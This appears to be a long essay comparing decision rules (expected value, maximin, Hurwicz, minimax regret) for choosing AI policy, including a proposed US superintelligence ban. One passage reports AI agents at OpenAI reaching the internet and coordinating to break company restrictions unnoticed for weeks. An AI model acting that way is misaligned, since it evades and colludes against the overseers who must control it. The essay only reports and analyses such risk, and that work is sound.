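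That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets society wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
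| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. A society starting at 20% reaches that level in eight months, and one starting at 50% needs more than nine years. Faster research makes it worth waiting for a much lower risk, but society also reaches that lower level sooner.

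The best time to launch changes with the value Bostrom assigns to a year of life. When the risk is 50% and never falls, discounting future years by 3% annually changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. Making life after superintelligence twice as good changes it back to launching now.

Bostrom also supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many versions with this assumption, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

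Most of the controversy is about whose interests count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper's calculation to support acceleration, even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that concern for existing people alone is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but could be one part of a more plausible view. Including future generations could change the answer completely. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that counting them could make even very long delays worthwhile if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

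### What later economists changed

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and may prefer not to build transformative AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes only if utility has no upper bound, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

In Jones's model, a society that stops using AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question this kind of baseline in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the total risk by bringing forward protective technology and by making people rich enough to want more safety. They find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

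Competition makes a single planner a poor description of what will happen. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a two-player race with a planner who maximizes the players' combined expected welfare. The planner counts both players' losses from ruin, and so requires a larger prize before deploying than a competing player would. Jones and Bostrom calculate what would be best for a society that could control its own pace.

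*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, total utility and survival, as measures of payoff, leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. A planner can accept this objection and still maximize expected value by changing the payoffs in the table, although it's hard to know what to change them to.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, doesn't use expected value to handle uncertainty about how productive safety research is, the question that matters most for waiting. Bostrom's table needs a rate of progress that nobody has measured. Gan instead looks for rules that limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, meeting both limits requires research to be at least 57% as productive as those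 judgments imply. Under one policy that meets them when productivity is somewhat above that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

### When the best guess is wrong

Gan's approach reflects a general worry about Broome's advice. A policy that is best under the planner's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad describe this worry as the main motive for robust methods.

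In Jones's first model, for example, doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best plan under logarithmic utility from 40 years of AI to none. Suppose society believes the 1% figure and commits to 40 years. On a scale where doing without AI is worth 6, the plan is worth 6.7 if the figure is right, a gain of 0.7. If the true figure is 2%, the chance of extinction is 55% and the plan is worth only 4.5, a loss of 1.5.

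Defenders of expected value can reasonably reply that this society has applied the rule badly. If it thinks the two figures equally likely, it should include both in the calculation, and the best plan is then to use the AI for about seven and a half years. The same applies to the government in the AI table. With a credence of 0.6 in short timelines and 0.1 in hard alignment, it chooses Proceed. But if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a better-informed person would put hard alignment at 0.6 instead, its own credence should be 0.2, and Build then has a slightly higher expected value.

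Savage's general point, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, is that anyone who can assign probabilities to the different probability estimates can average them into one. The objection returns if the planner has no basis for the one chance in five either, but the dispute is then about whether usable probabilities exist rather than how to use them.

*Sensitivity analysis*, or repeating the calculation with different inputs, can show whether the dispute matters. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks what share of GDP should go to reducing the danger. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Jones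 then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly when the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

The runs averaged 8.1% of GDP, but that is not necessarily the best amount for someone who doesn't know which run is accurate. In the earlier example, the two best plans were 40 years and zero, which average 20, while the best single plan under uncertainty was 7.5 years. Sensitivity analysis is most useful when the same choice is best throughout the plausible range. When the best choice changes within that range, as in both of Jones's papers, the planner still has to weigh the inputs somehow.

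### The optimizer's curse

A planner who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that option, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose a foundation is choosing among four grants that are all really worth 50, and its estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 60 on average, so the foundation will usually be disappointed by the grant it funds. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

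The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because a wild guess is more likely than a careful estimate to rank highest. In AI planning, this favours the most speculative strategies. The standard correction is to shrink each estimate toward a prior, the value the planner expected before seeing the estimate, and to shrink noisier estimates more.

Suppose grants of this general kind are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An emergency plan is estimated at 90 with a typical error of 20, and a training programme at 75 with a typical error of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the emergency plan keeps only a fifth of its lead over the average and falls to 58. The training programme keeps four-fifths and falls to 70, which makes it the better choice.

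Shrinking estimates toward a prior removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right, so the curse comes from using raw estimates, not from maximizing expected value. But there is no long record of past AI transitions to base a prior on. A planner who assumes that most projects achieve little, and shrinks every estimate accordingly, may dismiss the few that would matter enormously.

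### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

If payoffs have no upper limit, an extremely unlikely outcome can determine which option has the highest expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance of a payoff of a trillion has an expected value of 1,000, more than a certain payoff of 100. Anyone who describes a large enough prize can therefore claim a higher expected value than any ordinary use of the money. In Jones's model, too, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction when γ is 1 or less, a result he finds unappealing.

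A limit on utility prevents this. On the AI table's scale of 0 to 100, a one-in-a-million possibility can change a strategy's expected value by at most 0.0001. Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's full set of axioms already implies such a limit, so it is less ad hoc than it may seem.

But a limit can be too high to stop a small chance of catastrophe from dominating the calculation. Broome thinks there must be some limit to how bad a catastrophe on a finite planet can be. He calculates that a 1% chance of billions of deaths is roughly comparable to the tens of millions of deaths that climate change is likely to cause anyway, so the catastrophe doesn't dominate. But if the people who would never be born also count, extinction could prevent tens of trillions of lives, and even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be equivalent to losing tens of millions. A much lower limit would avoid this result,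 but the planner would then see little difference between saving one trillion lives and saving ten trillion.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory changes the rule instead of the payoffs. It starts from a strategy's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious planner might square the chance. For the government with credences of 0.6 in short timelines and 0.1 in hard alignment, Proceed then scores:

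0 + 0.94² × 10 + 0.90² × 80 + 0.54² × 10 = 76.55

Build now wins narrowly with a score of 76.62, so the government switches to it, although Proceed led by 3.2 points on expected value. Squaring the probabilities reduces the weight of a one-in-a-million windfall to one in a trillion and roughly doubles the weight of a one-in-a-million disaster. The rule still needs credences, and an unlimited prize could still outweigh everything else. It also violates the sure-thing principle, so a planner who adopts it can no longer use Savage's theorem to defend the choice.

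## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

Buchak's cautious planner gives bad outcomes extra weight but still has to assign a probability to each outcome. Maximin ranks strategies only by their worst payoffs, so it doesn't need probabilities. Its supporters think this suits a technology that might cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. He is replying to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, whose writers held that extinction risks that nobody can quantify do not justify government restrictions on AI. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, and many scholars of regulation accept precaution when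 a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of such a technology, because its development is hard to predict and a majority of experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more.

The 10% figure is odd in an argument for maximin, which doesn't use probabilities. If the figure is good enough to act on, a planner can put it into an expected-value calculation. But Tokson may need it only to show that the catastrophe is a real possibility and should be among the outcomes considered. He also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't say this, because the rule doesn't weigh benefits against harms.

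Maximin can also recommend much stricter measures than Tokson does. He supports basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and compares regulation with leaving developers alone or taking a wait-and-see approach. If the government in the AI table could choose only between Proceed and Sprint, maximin would likewise pick the moderate option, Sprint, but it picks Halt when that is also available.

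Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from the same premise as Tokson but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If nobody can know in advance what harm generative AI will do, rules designed to prevent harm will miss much of it. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, with redress and perhaps insurance after harm occurs. Redress and insurance can work when people survive to pay and receive compensation, but not after extinction. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify maximin. The case also depends on how bad the worst outcome is and on what the cautious option gives up.

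### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would have. He argued that they would guard against ending up in the worst place. He defended maximin only as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and it fits best when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
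- The chooser cares little for any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose option A ends with either $100 or a bullet, and option B with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolhardy to choose A for an extra $50. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could rule out an option by inventing a disaster that might follow from it.

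Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the crops example is badly out of date and sees it as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

Specialists do give probabilities for AI outcomes, but their estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for instance, were far apart despite having access to much the same evidence. People dispute whether a government should act on such estimates, so it is unclear whether AI meets the first condition.

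People could hardly accept extinction, and there is some evidence that loss of control is realistic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes an incident that became known in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. According to the same account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident was far from a takeover, but it makes loss of control hard to dismiss as an invention.

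The condition that the decision-maker care little about the gains is hard to meet. In the AI table, Halt gives up 60 points in the short-easy column and 55 in the long-easy column. Jones's model gives defenders of maximin some support, because if extra consumption loses its value quickly, a rich society might reasonably care little about becoming richer. But the model also gives great weight to longer lives, and people who are poor or seriously ill have more to gain than the average American.

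A defender could reply that a halt only postpones the gains. But some people would die in the meantime, and Bostrom counts those deaths as the harm of waiting. A pause of a year or two therefore comes much closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein thinks maximin has a place in regulation, and he tests the argument for it against four objections.

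Critics say the argument is trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it should obviously pay the dollar. Sunstein takes this objection seriously because disputed precautions usually require giving up a lot. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might mean keeping people at home indefinitely, and eliminating it for AI would sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. To make maximin useful in such cases, a defender has to drop the condition that the decision-maker cares little for the gains. Sunstein says it is far from obvious that regulators should follow the rule without that condition.

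In the 1970s, economists objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while a second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would choose the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection because the odds are known in the example, while the argument for maximin concerns cases where nobody knows them. He accepts that the objection could work if regulators know the chance of disaster is tiny, even if they can't say exactly how tiny.

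The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage in denying that people ever face unknown probabilities, arguing that their choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein agrees that probabilities can be inferred from choices but thinks this proves little. An observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face dangers whose real odds are unknown.

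Sunstein thinks the strongest of the four objections is that complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can often at least put a risk within a range. He largely concedes this but thinks we now face some of the exceptions. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

### How much worse, and at what cost

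Sunstein doesn't recommend maximin as a general rule. He thinks whether to use it should depend largely on how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what the regulator loses by following maximin.

Suppose one option is worth 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another is worth 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first. That is a poor choice if 15 is much better than 10 and −6 is hardly worse than −5, but maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

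This example assumes that the numbers don't already show how much each difference matters, as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would. If they were such utilities, and both options did well in the same state and badly in the other, the first option would give up 5 points in the good state to gain 1 point in the bad one. A planner maximizing expected utility would choose it only if they thought the probability of the bad state was above five-sixths.

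Applying the two questions to the AI table gives a strong case against Proceed but a weaker one for Halt. Moving from Proceed to Sprint raises the worst payoff from 0 to 30 and lowers the payoff by 10 or 20 points if alignment is easy. Moving from Sprint to Halt raises the worst payoff by only another 10 and lowers the payoff by a further 50 or 30 points if alignment is easy. A planner who thinks those last 10 points separate a ruined civilisation from one that could recover should put a larger gap in the table.

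Maximin can also distort a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely and extremely bad. A society following maximin would spend heavily on every possible catastrophe and might have nothing left for the lesser hazards.

He finds a more attractive approach in experiments on how people think a society should distribute goods. Most participants chose to maximize the average while keeping everyone above a floor, rather than maximize only the average or only the minimum. If the government in the AI table set a floor of 30 and gave the four states equal weight, it would choose Sprint.

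Sunstein still favors caution when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. In such cases, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if society ends up taking too many.

### If the halt fails

Halt wins under maximin because its value never falls below 40, but that figure assumes that a halt works. Suppose the government adds a state in which any halt it declares will fail. Developers elsewhere might defy it and build very capable AI with less care, or a small group might capture the agency that enforces the halt and use the remaining AI systems to take power. The other strategies do moderately well in this state because they don't depend on a halt.

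| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Halt defied or captured | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| **Sprint** | 90 | 30 | 70 | 45 | 50 | **30** |
| **Build** | 85 | 5 | 95 | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| **Halt** | 40 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now picks Sprint, although none of the original payoffs has changed. It would do so no matter how unlikely the new state was, as long as Halt's payoff there was below 30. By contrast, a planner who maximized expected value and was otherwise certain of short timelines and hard alignment would prefer Halt to Sprint until the chance of a failed halt reached about 23%.

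A halt that some developers defy seems realistic enough to include. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a central argument against sweeping restrictions in the United States is that China would continue. In response, Sanders proposes a treaty modeled on Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, says that developers who fear extinction keep working partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both expressed support for slowing down if others do too, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. All three have reasons to defend their companies' work, but they also describe an incentive that a halt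 would have to overcome.

Opponents of the other strategies can add states too. For example, they could add one in which Sprint's hurried tests give false confidence and lead to disaster. If Sprint scored 0 there and Build scored at least 5, the maximin choice would switch to Build. Adding another state in which Build scored 0 would leave all four strategies tied. Gardiner's requirement of realism can prevent this, but someone then has to judge which states are realistic, and that is a judgement about likelihood, though a cruder one than assigning a probability.

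### The Hurwicz compromise

The Hurwicz rule gives some weight to the gains that maximin ignores. In Sunstein's example, it ranks the option paying 15 or −6 first whenever the weight on the best payoff is more than a sixth. If two options have equally bad worst cases but one has a much better best case, maximin ranks them equally. The Hurwicz rule favors the one with more to gain, as Sunstein also recommends. In the table with the failed halt, Sprint ranks first for weights below 0.75, Proceed ranks first for weights above it, and Halt never ranks first.

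One practical reason to look only at the extremes is that results can depend on a great many factors. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) point out in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* that people in this situation often summarise an option by its best and worst possible outcomes. Commentators do this with young basketball players before the NBA draft.

Bardier and colleagues also propose a criterion that doesn't need a weight. One option beats another only if it does better in both the best case and the worst case. If the planner knows nothing about the probabilities, this means comparing the highest and lowest payoffs in each row. In the original AI table, no strategy beats any other, because each one with a higher best payoff has a lower worst payoff. After the failed halt is added, Sprint and Build both beat Halt, but the criterion still doesn't rank Proceed, Sprint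 and Build against each other. Bardier and colleagues settle such cases by bringing back a weighted mix of the best and worst cases. A government can't work out the weight from evidence about AI, and because it acts for millions of people, it needs a better reason for choosing one than its own optimism.

The more serious fault is that the rule ignores middling outcomes. Suppose new research raised Sprint's payoff in the long-hard column from 45 to 85. Sprint's Hurwicz score would still be 30 + 60a, so the rule would rate both versions equally even though the new one dominates. A government using the rule would have no reason to pay for that research. Much of what governments can do about AI probably improves outcomes that are neither the best nor the worst.

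Hurwicz's proof is a partial defence for a planner who has no idea which states are more likely. But a government that thinks middling outcomes are more likely than extreme ones has good reason to take the middling ones into account.

### What recent calls for a halt rest on

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress, which would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has staff and clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations.

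The sponsors' announcement mostly describes what AI could do, such as helping someone make a bioweapon that kills tens of millions of people, and gives no probability of catastrophe. This fits maximin, but also an expected-value argument with the numbers left out. Sanders's statement in Stan is closer to an expected-value argument, because it compares AI development to racing towards a cliff. A driver who keeps going towards a cliff will go over it, so braking is the best choice under almost any rule.

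Two of the bill's supporters, both quoted by Cappelletti, give different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, says an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Expected value can support a ban on that basis, just as it favored Halt for the planner most worried about hard alignment. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." His reasoning is much closer to maximin, since he rejects the gamble without stating the odds. But he also grants that the gains could be enormous, so Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about them is not clearly met.

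Other campaign material relies on experts' warnings. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, begin with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. The campaign group ControlAI's collection of such statements, *AI Industry Leaders*, includes Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance of annihilation. Someone who accepts a number like that can use expected value, but the probability alone isn't enough to decide, because the acceptable risk depends on what AI would offer in return.

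Some supporters of a ban put the burden of proof on developers instead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in a statement that ControlAI publishes, says that superintelligence would first have to be safe, controllable and wanted by the public. Unlike a permanent ban, this leaves a way for development to resume, but it requires a standard for what counts as safe. Another statement in the same collection calls for regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which requires some estimate of the risk.

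The details of the bill affect how much society would give up to avoid the worst case. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill also bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say current models can do this, so the ban would apply to AI already in use. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Society would probably give up less under that version.

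Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. A permanent ban would give up the gains even if researchers later solved alignment, and a unilateral one would leave developers in other countries free to continue. Their continuing is one way a halt could lead to the outcome in the added column.

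## The case for minimizing the largest regret

Maximin gives no guidance if one possible future is hopeless. Suppose the government adds a column to the original AI table for a future in which civilisation collapses whatever anyone does, so every strategy has a payoff of 0. All four worst payoffs are then 0, and maximin ranks the strategies equally. Minimax regret still favours Sprint, because the best payoff in the new column is also 0 and every strategy therefore has zero regret there. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the same point about training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners, where scenarios in which success is impossible give every policy zero regret and so don't affect the choice of policy.

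Dominitz and Manski set out the rule formally in their paper on artificial superintelligence, where they call an option's largest regret its maximum distance from optimality. If that distance is small, the option does nearly as well as the best choice in every state on the list.

Their paper is about whether AI will handle missing data better than people do. They doubt that current methods will, and the paper doesn't recommend an AI strategy.

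### Letting evidence count

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and also warned that it could make people act as if they were completely ignorant, however much evidence they had (Manski, 2019, *Econometrics For Decision Making*).

In a medical trial, doctors may know how well the standard treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. Good results make it less likely that the new treatment is worse, but can't rule it out. Its worst case is therefore still worse than the standard treatment's, so maximin keeps the standard treatment whatever the trial finds. Minimax regret is much more sensible because, in a trial with groups of equal size, it comes close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves more generally that maximin typically preserves the status quo without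 using the data. Minimax regret can also ignore data in some problems, but this seems to be less of a concern in realistic ones.

The same problem would arise for a regulator who used maximin to decide whether to allow a new AI model. No set of safety tests can rule out that the model is dangerous. If the worst outcome of allowing the model is worse than doing without it, the regulator would refuse it no matter how many tests it passed, and so would have no reason to pay for any of them.

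Manski also likes the way regret handles mistakes. A conventional statistical test limits the chance of adopting a useless new treatment, usually to 5%. It allows a much higher chance of rejecting a good one, and it ignores how much patients lose in either case. The regret of a decision procedure in a given state of the world is the chance that it picks the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss from doing so. A 20% chance of losing 10 points gives a regret of 2, while a 5% chance of losing 60 points gives a regret of 3. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeats this case for regret, including the point that it treats the two kinds of error equally.

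According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists of policy choice have used the minimax approach, usually applied to regret, more than any other since a 2004 paper by Manski. The same review notes that researchers who calculate regret this way average over all the samples they might have drawn, so a low figure is evidence for their method but not for the particular recommendation it produces. Each regret in the AI table is the loss from choosing one strategy when another would have done better, with no samples to average over.

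### A climate policy chosen by regret

Climate policy is the fullest recent example of the rule in use. Economists study it with integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with economics (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). Emissions warm the planet, warming damages the economy, and cutting emissions costs money. The models give different results, which researchers often average.

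In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski objects to averaging the forecasts of climate models. Nobody has identified a best model, and one that reproduces the past well may still predict the future badly. Averaged forecasts tend to have smaller errors than a typical single model, but with squared errors this follows from algebra and is not evidence that the models are right. Manski would rather treat every credible model as a state that might be true, and in 2021 he and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in this way.

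Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) do this on a larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models by combining published parts: five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They had no agreed probabilities for these parts, so they treated each combination as a separate state. Within each combination, they used probabilities for uncertain numbers such as the strength of the damage.

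They then found the best policy for each of the 100 models, meaning the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare if that model were correct. They scored each of these 100 candidate policies under every model, which produced 10,000 results, and calculated each candidate's regret under each model by comparing it with the best policy for that model.

The candidate with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and removes carbon dioxide from the air after that. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C across the 100 states and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidates, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero after 2050. The policy that maximizes average welfare, with equal probability on each of the 100 models, takes nearly 30 years longer to reach net zero than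 the minimax-regret policy.

The faster policy does better because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. On average, exceeding the emissions of the best policy for the true state by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes about four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. The worst cases come from damage estimates in which warming slows economic growth, because those losses build up year after year.

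Some of the 30-year gap may reflect the different options available to each method rather than an aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues also picked the candidate with the lowest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. Ranking a fixed list by average regret with equal weights gives the same order as ranking it by average welfare, as in the AI table, so equal-weight averaging would pick the same candidate from the 100. The slower policy came from a separate search that wasn't limited to those 100 candidates.

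The researchers also acknowledge that their policies never change as people learn more, and that both of their estimates of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same older model and differ only in how soon large-scale carbon removal becomes possible. If the study had included more ways for rapid cuts to turn out very expensive, cutting too fast might also have produced large regrets.

### What an AI version would need

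An AI version of this study would need several credible models of how fast AI will progress, how hard alignment is, how much each policy changes the risk, and how good or bad the results would be. An analyst could combine the models, find the best strategy for each combination, and test it under all the others. Jones, Bostrom and Gan have each built some of the parts.

Climate researchers have much more to build on, because their models share the same basic physics and can be checked against past temperatures. Cai cites a best estimate of 3°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Nobody has a comparable range for how much a year of safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence.

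*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) places superintelligence in its most uncertain category, for systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. Engineers can judge a new aircraft design partly by its similarity to earlier aircraft. For superintelligence, people have to rely on analogies and theoretical arguments, and although they can check the reasoning, they can't check whether the conclusions are correct.

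The climate result also depended most on the two parts of the model researchers are least sure about: future economic conditions and the damage from warming. In an AI model, nearly every part would be that uncertain. The calculation could still help an analyst find the assumptions behind the largest regrets, but its recommendation would deserve much less trust.

### Restricting too much or too little

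Without such a model, a planner can still compare the two main mistakes AI regulators can make, overregulation and underregulation. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how research into dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, can lead to both. Too many false positives lead to overregulation, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation.

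Barrett and colleagues describe the consequences of wrongly rejecting or wrongly adopting a treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Signatories would agree not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. If countries don't sign and the book's argument is right, humanity goes extinct. If they halt frontier AI unnecessarily, they lose economic, scientific, medical and other benefits, and they may fall behind countries that refuse to sign or cheat.

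Let extinction be worth 0, safe superintelligence 100, and a world under the treaty t:

| | Superintelligence would be safe | Superintelligence would be deadly |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep developing** | 100 | 0 |
| **Sign the treaty** | t | t |

Maximin favors signing if t is above 0. Under minimax regret, the regret of signing unnecessarily is 100 − t and the regret of wrongly continuing is t. The planner therefore signs if t is above 50, meaning that life under the treaty is closer in value to safe superintelligence than to extinction. People who think extinction is far worse than missing out on superintelligence will put t well above 50.

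An expected-value planner who thought the two states equally likely would use the same cutoff. The two rules agree in this way for any choice between two options with two possible states. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a similar result for choosing between a current policy of known value and a new one whose value lies within a range. The minimax-regret choice is the one a planner would make if the new policy's expected value were the midpoint of that range.

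The risk of falling behind makes signing harder to justify. Suppose other countries might defy the treaty, and a country that signed would then get only 20 if superintelligence turned out to be safe. Its regret from signing could be as high as 80, so it should sign only if t is above 80. If others defied the treaty and superintelligence turned out to be deadly, everyone would die whether or not the country had signed, so neither option would carry any regret in that case.

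Extinction therefore adds to the regret of continuing only if the treaty would have prevented it. So it also matters whether a treaty is the best remedy and whether countries must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the danger itself. They also note that countries could sign later, or sign now and withdraw. If signing in two years would work just as well, not signing today causes little regret. But if someone might build a deadly superintelligence before then, the chance to sign later is worth much less.

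Manski usually limits regret by dividing a population between two treatments. With t at 60, the formula in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* would put 60% of the population under the treaty and leave 40% to continue developing AI. Doctors can divide patients this way because a bad treatment harms only the people who receive it. But a deadly superintelligence built in the countries that continued would also kill everyone in the countries that signed.

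### Removing an option nobody chose

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that an option can affect the choice even if the planner never picks it. In the AI table the rule picks Sprint, whose largest regret is 35, over Build, whose largest is 40. Suppose the government then learns that it can't enforce a halt and deletes that row. The best payoffs in the four columns are now 100, 30, 95 and 80, and the regrets become:

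| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 0 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| **Sprint** | 10 | 0 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| **Build** | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 | **25** |

The choice moves from Sprint to Build because regret in the short-hard column is no longer measured against Halt's payoff. Yet the government was never going to choose Halt, and the payoffs of Sprint and Build have not changed.

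The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski reports that Chernoff thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this condition the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

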